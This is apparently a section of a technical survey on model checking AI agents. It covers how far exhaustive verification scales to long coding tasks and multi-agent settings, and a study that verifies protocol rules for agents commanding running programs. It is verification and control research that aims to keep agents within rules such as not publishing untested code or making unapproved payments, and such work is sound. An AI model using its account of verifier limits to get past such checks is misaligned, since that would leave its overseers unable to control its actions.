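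### How far exhaustive checking has scaled

Dantas and colleagues found no study that model checks an agent on realistic long tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues that an agent must fix. Plans for such tasks may run to hundreds of actions, while the verified systems in their survey handle 5 to 30. Their systematic search ended on 29 May 2026 and covers 38 studies. A repeat search in September found ten relevant papers that the first had missed, which makes the finding less certain.

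They attribute the limit to exponential growth with the length of the plan, but that growth comes from storing the whole history, and the refund agent's 20 states cover runs of any length. For a coding agent, the difficulty is more likely to be how much information the verifier must store to check the rule. Checking "Never publish code unless the tests have passed since the last edit" requires storing only one yes-or-no value, provided that every edit and every publication goes through the harness. Checking "The repaired program works" requires the whole program, which no short list of predicates can replace.

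Model checking is harder with several agents. For one finite model, the time to check a formula in CTL, a branching-time logic, grows polynomially with the model's size. For several agents described separately, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of those descriptions, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time. A verifier might also check whether a group of agents can force an outcome whatever the others do. No algorithm can decide this in general if the agents can't see each other's state but remember everything they have observed. The refund rule doesn't need this check, since it only requires that no combination of choices leads to an unapproved payment.

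TraceFix went beyond 30 steps, with a counterexample of 97, but its models cover how agents coordinate and omit the work they do. *RECEIPT* (2026), from November, exhaustively checks a smaller problem, in which agents send commands to running programs that may exit between any two steps. TLC and a second checker explored every order in which the sender, an observer, the agent and the program could act, and they agreed on every configuration. All seven required properties held with the protocol's rules, but five failed without them. The checkers also confirmed that the agent could still reply to a live program, so the rules don't succeed merely by blocking everything. Tests with real processes and no language model then reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders when the matching rule was missing, which is good evidence that the finite model describes faults that can occur in the real software.
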